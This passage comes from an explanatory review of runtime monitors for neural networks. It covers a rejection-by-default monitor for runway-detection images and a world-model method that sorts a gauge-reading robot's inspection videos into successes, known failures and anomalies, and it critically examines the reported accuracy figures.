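where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and a_j is 1 if direction j is active and 0 otherwise. The constant b can't be positive, and no β_j can be negative. The monitor therefore leans towards rejection by default, and each active direction can only make acceptance more likely. This reverses the usual logic of anomaly detection: instead of looking for something strange, the monitor requires evidence that the things the network needs are present.

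With only 34 of the 512 directions, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. But the test only measured how well it separated images that contained the runway from images cropped to leave it out. Valentin and colleagues call the cropped images "out-of-model-scope". Their definition is narrower than that of Guérin and colleagues, because a network can also fail when the runway is in view. Errors of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, and the test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect them. The monitor also learned from images without a runway, so it did not rely on normal examples alone.

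### Failures that look familiar

Some failures happen so often that they form a recognisable group. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, studied a robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. Its known failures include misreading gauges that are partly hidden or seen from too wide an angle, and its anomalies include glare, shadow and blur. Ho and colleagues consider the known failures more dangerous because the robot then reports a wrong reading, whereas in the anomalous cases it reports none.

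They therefore draw one region around successful inspections and another around known failures. For each region, they train a network to predict the next frame of a video in compressed form. A new video's score is its largest prediction error, and it belongs to the region if that score is below a threshold set on separate examples. A video that fits only the success region counts as a success, one that fits only the failure region counts as a known failure, and one that fits neither counts as an anomaly. The robot responds differently in each case. It moves on after a success, returns later to a gauge it failed to read, and zooms in when the image is blurred.

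The test used 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies. With thresholds that accept 90% of the examples used to set them, the method classified about 91% of each group correctly. At 95%, accuracy fell to 76% for successes and 77% for anomalies. At 100%, the method recognised 9% of the successes and none of the failures or anomalies. Raising the thresholds enlarges both regions until they overlap, and the method can't classify a video that fits both.

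The 91% figure is uncertain because there were few videos. For successes, it means 41 out of 45, which is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%. Ho and colleagues also compared the three threshold levels on the test videos, so the best level probably did somewhat better than it would on new videos.

Mahalanobis distance seemed to do even better, detecting every anomaly at all three threshold levels, but its reported accuracy on successes was exactly 90%, 95% and 100%, the same as the levels themselves. The first two figures are impossible with 45 test videos, so all three probably describe the examples used to set the thresholds. Ho and colleagues warn that this score tends to overfit those examples.

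A separate failure region helps only with failures that someone has recorded. If the robot misreads a gauge in a new way that still looks like a good inspection, the video will fall inside the success region, and the robot will move on to the next gauge.
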